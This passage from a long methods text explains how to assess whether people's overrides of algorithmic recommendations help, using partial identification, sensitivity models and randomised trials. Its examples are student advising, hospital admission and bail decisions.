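Schechtman and colleagues also looked for links between first-year interventions and whether students were still enrolled or had graduated after four years, but found nothing significant. They suspect that the effects of particular meetings are no longer detectable after three years.

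### How reliable the five results are

All five adjusted p-values are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and some results change with the analysis. One adviser recorded only 10 of the 20 interventions, even when her notes described others. Excluding her students raises the p-value for recommending a schedule from 0.04 to 0.16, although Schechtman and colleagues describe the results as unchanged.

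That result is fragile for another reason. By the calculation used in the example with 10 pairs, coin tosses would produce a split of 24 to 8 or better 0.35% of the time. Correcting for 40 tests raises this to about 14%. The study's lower figure comes from 1,000 random reshuffles, with ties settled by chance.

When the researchers included students whose transfer status was unknown, correcting a schedule and discussing problems with progress no longer significantly predicted grades, but two other interventions did. Work on a degree plan significantly predicted grades only when "high" meant at least 3.5, one of six cut-offs they tried. Advice to schedule an appointment was the most consistent predictor, predicting worse grades at every cut-off and in all three groups of students.

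The matching also left out data from after students started college, so two matched students could have very different grades by their third year. If an adviser warned one of them about failing courses, the test could count the warning as use of information the algorithm lacked, even though the university had the grades on file. Schechtman and colleagues explain that the test isn't designed for data that change each term. But many early-warning systems could use such data, so a significant result doesn't show that the advisers knew anything such a system couldn't.

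The grade tests also have a timing problem because they compare advice during a term with that same term's average. A poor mid-term exam could both lead an adviser to step in and lower the student's average.

### What the advisers wrote

The advisers also left notes on some of their meetings, and Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of these notes. They then looked more closely at notes on the five significant interventions and recorded the adviser's reason when she clearly stated one. For comparison, they did the same for three interventions that weren't significant.

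Some notes describe judgments that would be hard to automate. One student felt uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser thought this was reasonable and advised the student to withdraw. Another student wanted to put off maths just to have a break from it, but needed more credits to stay on track. The adviser strongly encouraged that student to take the course in the autumn.

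The notes also suggest that advisers were often responding to students' problems rather than causing them. About two-thirds of the reasons advisers gave for telling students to schedule an appointment concerned low engagement, usually that the student had missed an appointment or never made one. Such students might well have got worse grades anyway. However, a university could easily record missed appointments and add them to an algorithm's data.

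The comparison with the other interventions is less clear. Schechtman and colleagues found that varied reasons from outside the administrative data were largely confined to the significant interventions. Advice about financial issues, which wasn't significant, fits this pattern because it mostly followed from unpaid fees and similar problems. But advice to balance courses better wasn't significant either, and advisers who gave it often mentioned course problems and credits, as they did when correcting schedules.

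The notes also contain little evidence about some of the most common interventions. Advisers worked on degree plans 1,810 times, but the researchers found only seven stated reasons. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, so the researchers looked at whether advisers tailored the schedule rather than why they recommended one. Many did tailor it, but the notes also show that students often asked for this advice, so confounding could explain the link with enrolment.

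### What "two out of three" means

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used expertise to target two out of three of their interventions. The five significant kinds of intervention account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions that advisers recorded, or 67%.

This figure counts every use of an intervention if that kind of intervention was significant. It includes all 1,601 schedule recommendations, whether an adviser spent an hour on the schedule or gave the student a standard one. It also includes 2,204 uses of the three interventions that predicted worse grades. The researchers say that significance is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, and even its necessity depends on faithfulness. So the 67% is the share that might have been expertly targeted, not the share that helped students.

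The figure is also sensitive to individual results. Excluding schedule recommendations lowers it to 48%, and excluding work on degree plans as well lowers it to 26%.

The figure is also not a share of overrides. The researchers had no access to the early-warning system's past risk scores or to details of how it worked, so they can't tell whether an adviser was responding to a warning, ignoring one or helping a student the system had missed. Even with the scores, it would be unclear what counted as an override, because a score can indicate that a student is at risk without recommending any of the 20 interventions. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that future studies record both the algorithm's output and how advisers used it.

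## Bounds on the effect of overrides under weaker assumptions

Even if a test shows that doctors know things the record leaves out, it doesn't show whether their overrides helped. The hospital's records can't show that either, but they do rule out some values of the effect. Partial identification means working out which values remain possible and how far each extra assumption narrows them.

### The worst-case range

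Let s be the share of overridden cases that turned out well, and s₀ the share that would have turned out well if the person had followed the recommendation. The override effect is s − s₀. The hospital knows that s is 75%. It doesn't know s₀, but no share can be below 0 or above 1, so:

s − 1 ≤ override effect ≤ s

For the 200 admitted patients, the effect lies between −25 points, if all of them would have done well at home, and +75 points, if none would have.

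This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so it can't show on its own whether overrides helped. Without outcome data, the range would be twice as wide, from −100 to +100. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran used the same idea for missing survey data in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski applied it to causal effects in 1990.

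With only 200 admissions, the 75% also has a margin of error of about 6 points, which widens the range to roughly −31 to +81. A larger sample would remove only this extra width.

The team's gain equals the override effect times the override rate, so its range is narrower than that of the override effect. At a rate of 20%, the gain lies between −5 and +15 points. If the doctors had overridden 2% of recommendations with the same results, it would lie between −0.5 and +1.5 points. A hospital where overrides are rare can therefore put narrow bounds on their overall effect without assuming anything about why doctors made them.

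The same reasoning works for policies that cover everybody. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) bounds the effect of a hospital placement by filling in every missing outcome first as bad and then as good. For the 1,000 patients, this method shows that admitting everybody instead of discharging everybody would change the share who do well by between −77 and +23 percentage points.

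### Adding assumptions one at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) advises researchers to report how much each assumption narrows the range, so that readers can tell which ones produce the result. In the hospital, each of these assumptions on its own gives:

| Assumption | Admitted patients who would have done well at home (m) | Override effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
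| None | 0 to 200 | −25 to +75 |
| At home, admitted patients would have done no better than the discharged ones did | 0 to 180 | −15 to +75 |
| Admission never harms anybody | 0 to 150 | 0 to +75 |
| Admission never helps anybody | 150 to 200 | −25 to 0 |
| Between 40% and 85% of the admitted patients would have done well at home | 80 to 170 | −10 to +35 |
| The doctors' choices had nothing to do with how patients would do at home | 180 | −15 |

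The second row's assumption is plausible if doctors admit patients who look unwell. The row's lower limit, −15, is the naive comparison between admitted and discharged patients, treated as a worst case instead of an estimate. The assumption can be enough to show that the effect is positive. For example, if 95% of the admitted patients had done well, it would have put the override effect at +5 or more. But the assumption fails when people with good prospects seek out help, like the students who asked for advice on next term's timetable.

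If admission never harms anybody, every patient who would have done well at home also does well in hospital, so m can't exceed 150. The range then starts at zero, but only because the analyst assumed that admission does no harm. The opposite assumption, that admission never helps, fits the records equally well.

The textbook also mentions the assumption that people always choose the better decision for each case, and choose the treatment (here, admission) when both decisions would lead to the same outcome. Under this assumption, doctors would have discharged only patients who would do well at home and badly in hospital. The hospital's records contradict this, because 80 of the discharged patients did badly. If doctors could choose either decision in a tie, the assumption would fit the records and give a range from 0 to +75, but the analyst would again have assumed the sign of the effect.

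The 40% and 85% limits would have to come from outside the records, perhaps from another hospital that sent similar patients home. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on limits like these, with a lowest and a highest possible rate for each kind of record. To conclude that the overrides helped, the hospital would need an upper limit below 75%.

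### The break-even point

An analyst can also work backwards to calculate how different the admitted patients must have been from the discharged patients for the overrides to help. The overrides helped on average if more than 50 of the 200 admitted patients would have done badly at home. At exactly 50, their odds of doing badly are 50 to 150, or 1 to 3. The discharged patients' odds were 80 to 720, or 1 to 9. The overrides therefore helped on average if the admitted patients' odds of doing badly at home were more than three times the discharged patients' odds.

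With b for the share of followed cases that turned out well, the general formula is:

break-even odds ratio = [(1 − s)/s] ÷ [(1 − b)/b]

The overrides break even when the difference in the two groups' prospects, expressed as an odds ratio, equals the odds ratio between their recorded outcomes. They help if the difference in prospects is larger.

A doctor can compare the figure of three with risk factors she knows. In the frailty example, 90 of the 200 admitted patients would have done badly at home, so their odds of a bad outcome there were more than seven times those of the discharged patients. But the break-even point doesn't show how likely such a difference is.

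### Sensitivity models

Sensitivity models limit how strongly unobserved context could have affected the decision, and then work out what this implies for the effect. In Rosenbaum's model, the limit Γ (gamma) applies to any two patients with the same record x but different context, u and u′:

1/Γ ≤ odds(D = 1 | x, u) ÷ odds(D = 1 | x, u′) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, context has no influence on who gets admitted, and if Γ is 2, context can at most double the odds of admission.

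Tan's marginal sensitivity model instead compares each patient's odds with the overall odds for that record:

1/Λ ≤ odds(D = 1 | x, u) ÷ odds(D = 1 | x) ≤ Λ

An odds ratio is the same in both directions, which lets us turn Γ into a range. If the odds of admission differ by at most a factor of Γ between patients who would do badly at home and those who would not, then the odds of doing badly at home differ by at most the same factor between admitted patients and those sent home. The odds for admitted patients therefore lie between 1/(9Γ) and Γ/9.

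For Tan's model, start from the 80 discharged patients who did badly. The overall odds of admission are 1 to 4, so the odds for patients like these lie between 1/(4Λ) and Λ/4. Between 20/Λ and 20Λ of the admitted patients would then have done badly at home. (When Λ is above 9, a similar limit based on the 720 who did well is tighter.)

| Value of Γ or Λ | Override effect with Rosenbaum's Γ | Override effect with Tan's Λ |
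|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −15 |
| 2 | −20 to −7 | −20 to −5 |
| 3 | −21 to 0 | −22 to +5 |
| 5 | −23 to +11 | −23 to +25 |

Tan's ranges are wider because two patients' odds can lie on opposite sides of the overall odds and so differ by a factor of up to Λ². The range reaches zero when Γ is 3, but when Λ is only 2.5. An analyst confident that Γ was no more than 2 could conclude that the overrides did harm on average, while allowing that doctors used some private information.

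### Defending a value

The records can't determine Γ, since they fit every value of m from 0 to 200, so analysts often use recorded factors to choose it. Suppose that elsewhere in the hospital's data, a fast pulse doubles the odds of admission among otherwise similar patients. An analyst might argue that hidden context is unlikely to matter more than a fast pulse, and so set Γ to 2. *PUID* (2026), a method for recommender systems, calculates a separate limit for each user and item from recorded features. It assumes that hidden factors of the same type contribute in proportion to the recorded ones.

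This argument is weak for overrides, because people often override an algorithm when they notice something they consider decisive. In the frailty example, doctors admitted 160 of the 240 frail patients and 40 of the other 760. The odds of admission were 2 to 1 for frail patients and 1 to 18 for the rest, so Γ would have to be at least 36. In the two worlds with identical records, the tremor multiplies the odds by 81. With a Γ of 36, the override effect could be anywhere from about −25 to +55, which is not much narrower than the range with no assumption.

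Choosing a small Γ therefore means assuming that doctors rarely act on decisive facts missing from the data. This assumption is easier to defend where decision-makers have little access to outside information, as in the Utah bail study. Elsewhere, an analyst could report the break-even point and let readers judge whether the hidden differences were that large.

### Deciding which cases to leave to people

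A hospital could also use these limits to decide which patients to leave to doctors and which to the algorithm alone. In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2023; conference version 2025), Gao and Yin learn two rules together. The first, φ(x), is the probability of leaving a case with record x to a person. The second, π(d | x), is the probability that the algorithm chooses decision d in the remaining cases.

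For cases left to people, past outcomes are a direct guide, because people made the past decisions. For the algorithm's cases, the method has to reweight the records. If doctors admitted one in five patients with a certain record, each admitted patient would normally stand in for five. In general, the standard weight w is one divided by the probability of the decision the patient received. Hidden context can make this weight wrong, but under Tan's model the true weight W must satisfy:

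1 + (w − 1)/Λ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Λ(w − 1)

The method then chooses the two rules that do best under the least favorable weights. With L for the loss in a case (how bad the outcome was) and C for the cost of a person's time, the objective is:

min over φ, π of max over W of { mean[φ(X)(L + C)] + Σ_d mean_W,d[(1 − φ(X)) π(d | X) L] − B }

Here mean_W,d is the weighted average over past cases that received decision d, and B is the loss under a baseline policy that the new system has to beat.

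Take the hospital, where 13% of patients do badly under the doctors' decisions, and ignore the cost of the doctors' time. If the doctors are the baseline and Λ is 2, the method finds that at most 12.9% would do badly if the hospital discharged everybody, so it gives every case to the algorithm. If Λ is 2.5, the worst case is 14.1%, so it leaves every case to the doctors. (The exact worst cases are 12% and 13%. The method's limits are looser because the weights needn't add up to 1,000 patients, and Gao and Yin suggest sharper limits as future work.)

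The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is to discharge everybody, the method keeps that policy at every value of Λ, because the records aren't enough to establish that the doctors do better. So when Λ is 2.5, the choice between the doctors and the algorithm depends entirely on which one the hospital uses as the baseline.

Gao and Yin prove that, with high probability, the system's true loss relative to the baseline is no higher than the worst-case estimate plus an error term. For sufficiently simple rules, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. A negative worst-case estimate from a large enough sample therefore implies a real improvement. The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie within the limits set by the chosen Λ. It also requires strict overlap even after accounting for hidden context, a condition that fails if doctors always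 admit patients with a certain symptom.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one, where the true Λ was about 12, the system did better than people alone for a range of chosen values near 12, while a cautious algorithm without people almost never did. Gao and Yin also used data on loan applicants and data from a stroke trial, but simulated the loan officers' and doctors' decisions. In those tests, setting Λ too high reduced the gains, though the system still improved on the baseline. Another test used real answers from five people who labelled sentences as scientific or not, but the researchers simulated the losses and created the confounding by deleting some cases.

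None of these tests used records of decisions in which people acted on real context missing from the data. The method also assumes that either a person or the algorithm decides each case alone, so it doesn't cover a doctor who sees the algorithm's recommendation and then overrides it.

Other simulations support the cautious approach when confounding is strong. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) derives its bounds from an instrument, a variable that affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome. As the researchers strengthened the hidden confounding, methods that assumed there was none performed much worse, while methods based on bounds stayed close to the best cautious rule. That rule's performance also declined gradually, because stronger confounding widened the bounds.

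### Comparing rules when outcomes are missing

Selective labels add to the uncertainty, but much of it doesn't affect a comparison between a person and an algorithm. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each assess 1,000 defendants. As in the Dane County study, whether a decision is correct depends only on whether the defendant would engage in misconduct if released.

| | Defendants | Would engage in misconduct if released |
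|---|---|---|
| Both release | 640 | 64 |
| Only the judge releases | 60 | 15 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 50 | not observed |
| Both detain | 250 | not observed |

The judge's accuracy lies between 62.1% and 92.1%, and the algorithm's between 59.1% and 89.1%. Subtracting the judge's range from the algorithm's suggests that the algorithm could be anywhere from 33 percentage points less accurate to 27 points more accurate. Guerdan and colleagues show that this range narrows after removing the uncertainty the two share, because when both detain a defendant, they are either both right or both wrong.

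Only the overrides affect this comparison. Among the 60 defendants whom only the judge released, the judge was right about 45 and the algorithm about 15, which puts the algorithm 3 points behind. The other 50 overrides could change this gap by up to 5 points in either direction, so the algorithm could be anywhere from 8 points behind the judge to 2 points ahead. The judge was more accurate if more than 10 of those 50 defendants would have engaged in misconduct if released.

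Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 records from a care programme for high-risk patients, using a synthetic version of data that Obermeyer and colleagues released in 2019. Doctors had used a risk score to help them choose whom to enrol. Under Tan's model, the algorithm alone did worse than doctors with the score on one measure, the share of rejected patients who were correctly rejected. This held in every subgroup except white patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Guerdan and colleagues caution that their assessment isn't conclusive because the analysis was narrow and the data synthetic.

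Ben-Michael and colleagues derive bounds for similar comparisons from trial data, without having to limit the hidden confounding.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare an existing algorithm with other algorithms instead of with a person. They ask whether any alternative is more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair. They measure fairness by the difference between the two groups' rates of receiving a decision, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. When deciding whom to release, judges may have used information that the algorithms lack.

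This approach assumes that the existing algorithm was right in every case where the outcome is missing. Suppose an alternative disagrees with it about 100 defendants, of whom the judge released 70. The alternative was right about 55 of those released and the existing algorithm about 15. Even if the existing algorithm was right about all 30 detained defendants, whose outcomes are missing, the alternative was right more often, by 55 to 45.

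Liu and colleagues prove that if some alternative still does better than the existing algorithm when the missing outcomes are filled in this favorably, then one alternative improves accuracy for both groups without reducing fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof requires every kind of record to include some released people with each outcome. If no alternative does better under the favorable filling-in, the data can't rule out that the existing algorithm is already as good as any alternative on these criteria.

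This doesn't measure the override effect, but if a better algorithm certainly exists, some overrides may have helped only by correcting a poor recommendation.

Liu and colleagues add two assumptions to get a single value instead of a range. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same record, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to the outcome itself or to group membership. The second is overlap, meaning that people with any given record have some chance of having their outcome observed. An analyst can then weight each observed outcome by one divided by the probability of observing it. If a court releases 80% of defendants with a certain record, each released defendant counts as 1.25 people. Liu and colleagues also require strict overlap for their estimates to be reliable.

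The first assumption holds if a computer decides whom to release by a lottery based only on the record. Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail when decisions draw on "soft information", such as interviews or unrecorded history. A judge or doctor might also learn about a broken leg from this kind of information.

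## What a randomised experiment adds

The hospital can't learn from its records how the 200 admitted patients would have done at home. It could find out from an experiment, without singling out those patients. It needs only one more average, the share of patients who do well if it carries out every recommendation.

### One missing average

Suppose the hospital takes new patients with the same record and sends a random sample of them home, whatever the doctors think. About 80% of the sample will be patients whom the doctors would have discharged anyway, and the records show that 90% of such patients do well at home. The other 20% are patients whom the doctors would have admitted, and their rate at home is the unknown one. The sample's average combines the two:

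average if every case follows the recommendation = 80% × 90% + 20% × unknown rate

The first term is 72%, so the hospital can solve for the unknown rate:

| Share of the sample who do well | Unknown rate | Override effect |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | (82 − 72)/20 = 50% | 75 − 50 = +25 points |
| 87% | (87 − 72)/20 = 75% | 75 − 75 = 0 |
| 90% | (90 − 72)/20 = 90% | 75 − 90 = −15 points |

The break-even point is 87% because 87% of patients do well under the doctors' own decisions. Rearranging the earlier identity gives the override effect as the team's gain divided by the override rate.

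If 95% of the sample did well, the unknown rate would have to be 115%, which is impossible. The average must lie between 72% and 92%. A result clearly outside those limits would show that the sample and the records describe different kinds of patients, or that one of them contains errors.

Smaller differences between the two groups of patients are harder to notice but still matter. If the sample were slightly healthier, so that 84% did well instead of 82%, the estimated override effect would fall from +25 to +15 points. Dividing by an override rate of 20% multiplies every error by five, including errors due to chance. With 1,000 patients in the sample and 1,000 in the records, the estimate of +25 has a margin of error of about 16 points. If doctors overrode only 2% of recommendations, errors would be multiplied by 50, and the hospital would need a far larger trial.

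A hospital may also refuse to send home a patient whom a doctor believes to be in danger. If doctors can withdraw such patients from the trial, the trial's average result excludes the overrides they feel most strongly about.

### Using the doctor's intended choice

The same calculation can be used to make better decisions as well as to evaluate past ones. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, treat the decision a person would make if left alone as one more fact about the case. Before anyone acts, the hospital asks the doctor whether she would admit the patient, and a rule uses both her answer and the patient's record to decide whether to admit.

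An ordinary rule picks the decision d with the highest E[Y(d) | X = x]. A superoptimal rule picks the decision with the highest E[Y(d) | D = d′, X = x], where d′ is what the doctor intends. It is at least as good as any rule based on the record alone, and at least as good as the doctor's own decisions, because a rule that uses d′ can also ignore it or always follow it.

For a choice between two decisions, Stensrud and colleagues show that an analyst can work out the rule under three conditions:

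- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision the patient received.
- Positivity: another name for overlap, so people sometimes make each decision for every kind of record.
- Known averages: for every kind of record, the analyst can identify the average outcome if everybody received each decision, E[Y(0) | X = x] and E[Y(1) | X = x].

The third condition is the hardest to meet, but a randomised trial can meet it if its patients come from the same population as the records. None of the conditions rules out confounding. With three or more possible decisions, however, the subtraction would leave more than one unknown rate.

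The hospital's rule depends on both averages. Here are three possible results of a trial, compared with the 870 patients in 1,000 who do well under the doctors' decisions:

| If all go home | If all are admitted | Patients the doctors would discharge | Patients the doctors would admit | Best rule | Do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 75% | 90% at home, 75% admitted | 50% at home, 75% admitted | Do what the doctor intends | 870 |
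| 90% | 75% | 90% at home, 75% admitted | 90% at home, 75% admitted | Discharge everybody | 900 |
| 90% | 88% | 90% at home, 91% admitted | 90% at home, 75% admitted | Do the opposite | 910 |

In the third case, the doctors' choices contain useful information, but the doctors act on it the wrong way round. Someone relying on an ordinary trial would discharge everybody, which helps 10 fewer patients than reversing each of the doctors' decisions.

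Stensrud and colleagues trace a similar argument to Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), who studied bandit problems with unobserved confounders. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options and has to learn from the results how good each one is. They proposed that the agent should consider its own inclination before choosing. For example, suppose a casino sets each of two machines to pay less to the kind of gambler who is drawn to it. A trial that assigns gamblers to machines at random would find that both pay the same on average. But a gambler who notices which machine attracts her, and plays the other, wins more.

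If the decision is unconfounded given the record, the two kinds of rule are identical, as the earlier dilemma implies. So if a rule does better by using the doctor's intentions, that is evidence that she has information missing from the record, but not that she uses it well.

### Trials that record or respect the choice

Most trials don't record what the doctor would have done. If one does, an analyst can take the patients whom doctors wanted to admit and directly compare those assigned to go home with those assigned to be admitted, without any subtraction. Stensrud and colleagues also describe a trial with three arms, in which patients go to intensive care, stay out of it, or get whichever of the two the doctor prefers. The third arm replaces the hospital's past records, and randomisation makes it comparable with the other two.

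A trial of vitamin A in northern Sumatra, which they reanalyse, illustrates the subtraction. Researchers randomly chose which of 450 villages to offer supplements, and the data cover 10,231 children in villages with the offer and 10,919 in villages without it. Some children who were offered the supplement didn't take it, and their families' choices may have been related to the children's health. But nobody in the other villages could get it, so those villages show how all the children would have done without vitamin A. The children who were offered the supplement but didn't take it show how the non-takers do without it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the missing rate for the children who would take it.

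For these children, the supplement raised 12-month survival by an estimated 0.32 percentage points. For children who wouldn't take it, the data only show that the effect lies between −33 and +0.69 points. The trial therefore answered the question about people's actual choices, but not whether every child should receive vitamin A.

Stensrud and colleagues also applied their method to 13,011 patients whom staff at 48 British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. They had no trial here, so they used bed occupancy as an instrument, assuming that occupancy affected survival only through who got a bed.

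| Who decides on prompt admission | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 86% | 85% to 86% |
| Best rule from the record | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Best rule from the record and the doctor's choice | 97% | 77% to 100% |
| The same, with bed occupancy added | 98% | 77% to 100% |

Occupancy can help because it changes what can be inferred from a doctor's choice. If doctors admit almost everybody when beds are free but only the sickest patients when beds are short, a decision to admit is stronger evidence of severe illness on a busy day. But the intervals are too wide to show that any of the rules would beat the doctors, and Stensrud and colleagues caution against strong conclusions.

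Even a rule learned from a large trial could stop working if doctors changed how they answered. A doctor may answer differently if she knows that an algorithm will use her answer, and one who learns that her past admissions did harm may stop wanting to admit similar patients. The guarantee also applies only if people follow the combined rule. If they override it, the hospital has to evaluate those overrides too.

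### Randomising what the judge sees

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment was less intrusive because it randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation and left every decision to the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this design is possible even where the law requires a person to decide. They analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 of 30 months of randomisation, excluding later arrests of the same people so that one case was less likely to influence another.

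| | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without a deposit | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). In most of the cases where a judge "followed" the tool, the judge would probably have made the same decision without it.

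This design measures the effect of showing the recommendation. It doesn't supply the missing average for the override effect, because the court didn't carry out every recommendation in either arm. Showing the recommendation could make no difference even if the overrides that remained were very good or very bad.

What the trial does identify is the change in the judge's mistakes, which are, as before, releases followed by misconduct and needless cash bail. The court never observes the second kind, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two arms. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

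| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, misconduct | 120 | 115 | 5 fewer mistakes |
| Released, no misconduct | 580 | 600 | 20 more correct releases |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well if released | N − 580 | N − 600 | 20 fewer mistakes |

Nobody knows how many defendants would behave well if released, but randomisation makes that number about the same in both arms, so it cancels out of the comparison. The tool would have prevented 25 mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes in each arm is still unknown.

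In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, and the overall rate of mistakes was unchanged. They present these results as an illustration of their method using interim data, not as the trial's final findings. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

The experiment had no arm in which the tool decided alone, so it can only put bounds on the tool's performance relative to the judge's. These bounds can still be informative, because the outcomes of many disagreements are known. When the judge saw the recommendation, she released 162 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the court could observe their behaviour. The uncertainty is limited to the 70 cases in which she imposed cash bail although the tool recommended release.

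Suppose 117 of the 162 behaved well and 45 didn't. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the tool would have made 72 more mistakes than the judge in those cases. Even if it was right about all 70 of the others, it would still have made 2 more mistakes in total. The 117 is invented, and this calculation ignores sampling error. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the bounds further by combining both arms and using information about each defendant.

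Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, they also reported that the tool would have imposed unnecessary bail more often on non-white than on white defendants, a disparity they did not find in the judge's decisions. They tested a large language model on the same cases, and it also did worse than the judge. Researchers can use a single trial to evaluate any algorithm this way, as long as they can compute what it would have decided in each case.

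Like the accuracy measure they rest on, these comparisons aren't estimates of the override effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that their method also works with observational data if whether a case comes with a recommendation is as good as random, given the recorded facts. This could happen if a court's software failed on certain days for reasons unrelated to the defendants. That assumption is much easier to defend than the usual one, that the decision itself is as good as random given those facts, because it allows judges to use anything they know about a defendant. However, the comparison measures the effect of having the tool, as in the trial.

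### The Triage Score

Whether bail is worthwhile depends on what would happen with and without it. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score to assess this, using the Utah trial as their example. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to belong to each of four groups. Three correspond to the safe, preventable and risky groups described earlier, with the risky group renamed "hopeless". The fourth, "backlash", consists of defendants who would be rearrested only if given cash bail.

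An ordinary risk score predicts only what a defendant would do if released, so a "preventable" defendant, whose behaviour bail would change, can get the same score as a "hopeless" one, whose behaviour it wouldn't. Imai and colleagues develop the framework but do not build a score for courts to use.

The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases, and judges there disagreed with the tool far more often than in Dane County. When judges saw the tool, they overrode it harshly in 46.1% of cases and leniently in 5.6%. Without the tool, judges were harsher than its recommendation in 52.7% of cases.

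To decide whether showing the tool was an improvement, Imai and colleagues assign losses to cash bail and to new crimes. They also allow for regret, such as regret over imposing bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. But nobody observes the same defendant's outcomes both with and without bail, so the data can't establish how many defendants have each combination of outcomes.

Their solution is to require that the value of a decision be the sum of one term for the outcome that happened and another for the outcome that would have happened under the alternative. An analyst then needs only the average outcome under each decision, not the number of defendants in each group. To obtain those averages, Imai and colleagues assume, as discussed earlier, that the judge's decision is unconfounded given the file. But if there are only two possible decisions, randomisation is enough to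 compare judges with and without the tool, without that assumption.

With two possible decisions, the restriction also means that regretting each needless bail decision by some amount leads to the same choices as adding that amount to the value of each release without a crime. Regret makes more of a difference when judges can choose between several amounts of bail.

Whether the tool helped in the trial depends on how one values the outcomes. Judges imposed less cash bail when they saw the tool, so showing it looks better the more harm one assumes bail does. Giving more weight to regret also favors showing the tool at first, but the effect weakens at higher weights because the chosen formula also increases the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have kept from reoffending. A court would have to decide how to value the outcomes before it could use the result.

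### Models that nobody has trialled

Developers often update a model after its trial, and a new trial for every version is rarely feasible. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier trial to bound how well people would perform with a new model. The method suits tasks such as diagnosis, where researchers can later establish which predictions were correct and the prediction doesn't change the correct answer.

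They make three main assumptions about how people respond:

- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- People trust a more accurate model more. The same correct prediction therefore does at least as much good coming from a better model, and the same incorrect prediction does at least as much harm.
- If a model makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alert, its accuracy doesn't affect the outcome.

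For example, suppose a new model raises alerts for 100 patients whom the old model didn't flag. Of these, 70 have the disease and 30 don't. In the old trial, 40 of the 70 and 27 of the 30 did well without an alert. Under the first assumption, at least 40 of the 70 and at most 27 of the 30 would do well with the new alerts. So between 40 and 97 of the 100 patients would do well, compared with a range of 0 to 100 without the assumption.

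Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from the Dane County trial, but simulated the judges' responses and the outcomes. The table compares the width of the bounds with the width from an earlier method by Chen and Oberst (2025), for an outcome that runs from 0 to 1.

| Simulated setting | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of one model, then a lower threshold for alerts | 0.33 | 0.70 |
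| Trial of one model, then a newly trained model | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| No trial, few alerts | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| No trial, many alerts | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The new bounds contained the true value each time. In the last two settings, the researchers used only data from before anyone had a model, which they treated as a trial with only a control group. But the simulated judges responded more strongly to alerts from more precise models, much as the method assumes, and real judges might not respond this way.

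Overrides are the main threat to the first assumption. If doctors distrust a model enough to do the opposite of what it suggests, a correct prediction can lead to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. A trial of two models can reveal some of these failures. The assumption fails if patients for whom only one model was correct did better on average with the incorrect model. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, because benefits to some patients can offset harm to others in the average, and people may respond differently to the next model.

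### Averages and individuals

Even a perfect trial doesn't show how many patients an override helped. Suppose the hospital's trial finds that 50% of the overridden patients would have done well at home, compared with the 75% who did well after admission. The average gain is 25 points, but it is consistent with very different effects on the 200 patients:

| | Fewest patients helped | Most patients helped |
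|---|---|---|
| Do well only if admitted (helped) | 50 (25%) | 100 (50%) |
| Do well only at home (harmed) | 0 | 50 (25%) |
| Do well either way | 100 | 50 |
| Do badly either way | 50 | 0 |

In both columns, 150 patients do well if admitted and 100 do well at home. Any split between the two columns is also possible, so the overrides helped between 25% and 50% of the patients and harmed up to 25%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow these ranges, because each patient still receives only one of the two decisions.

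Knowing what the doctors intended can narrow the range for how many of the whole group of 1,000 admission would help. If 82% would do well at home and 75% if admitted, a trial without the doctors' choices is consistent with admission helping nobody. If the hospital combines the trial with the records, it can conclude that admission would help at least 50 of the 200 patients whom the doctors chose, although it can't tell which ones.

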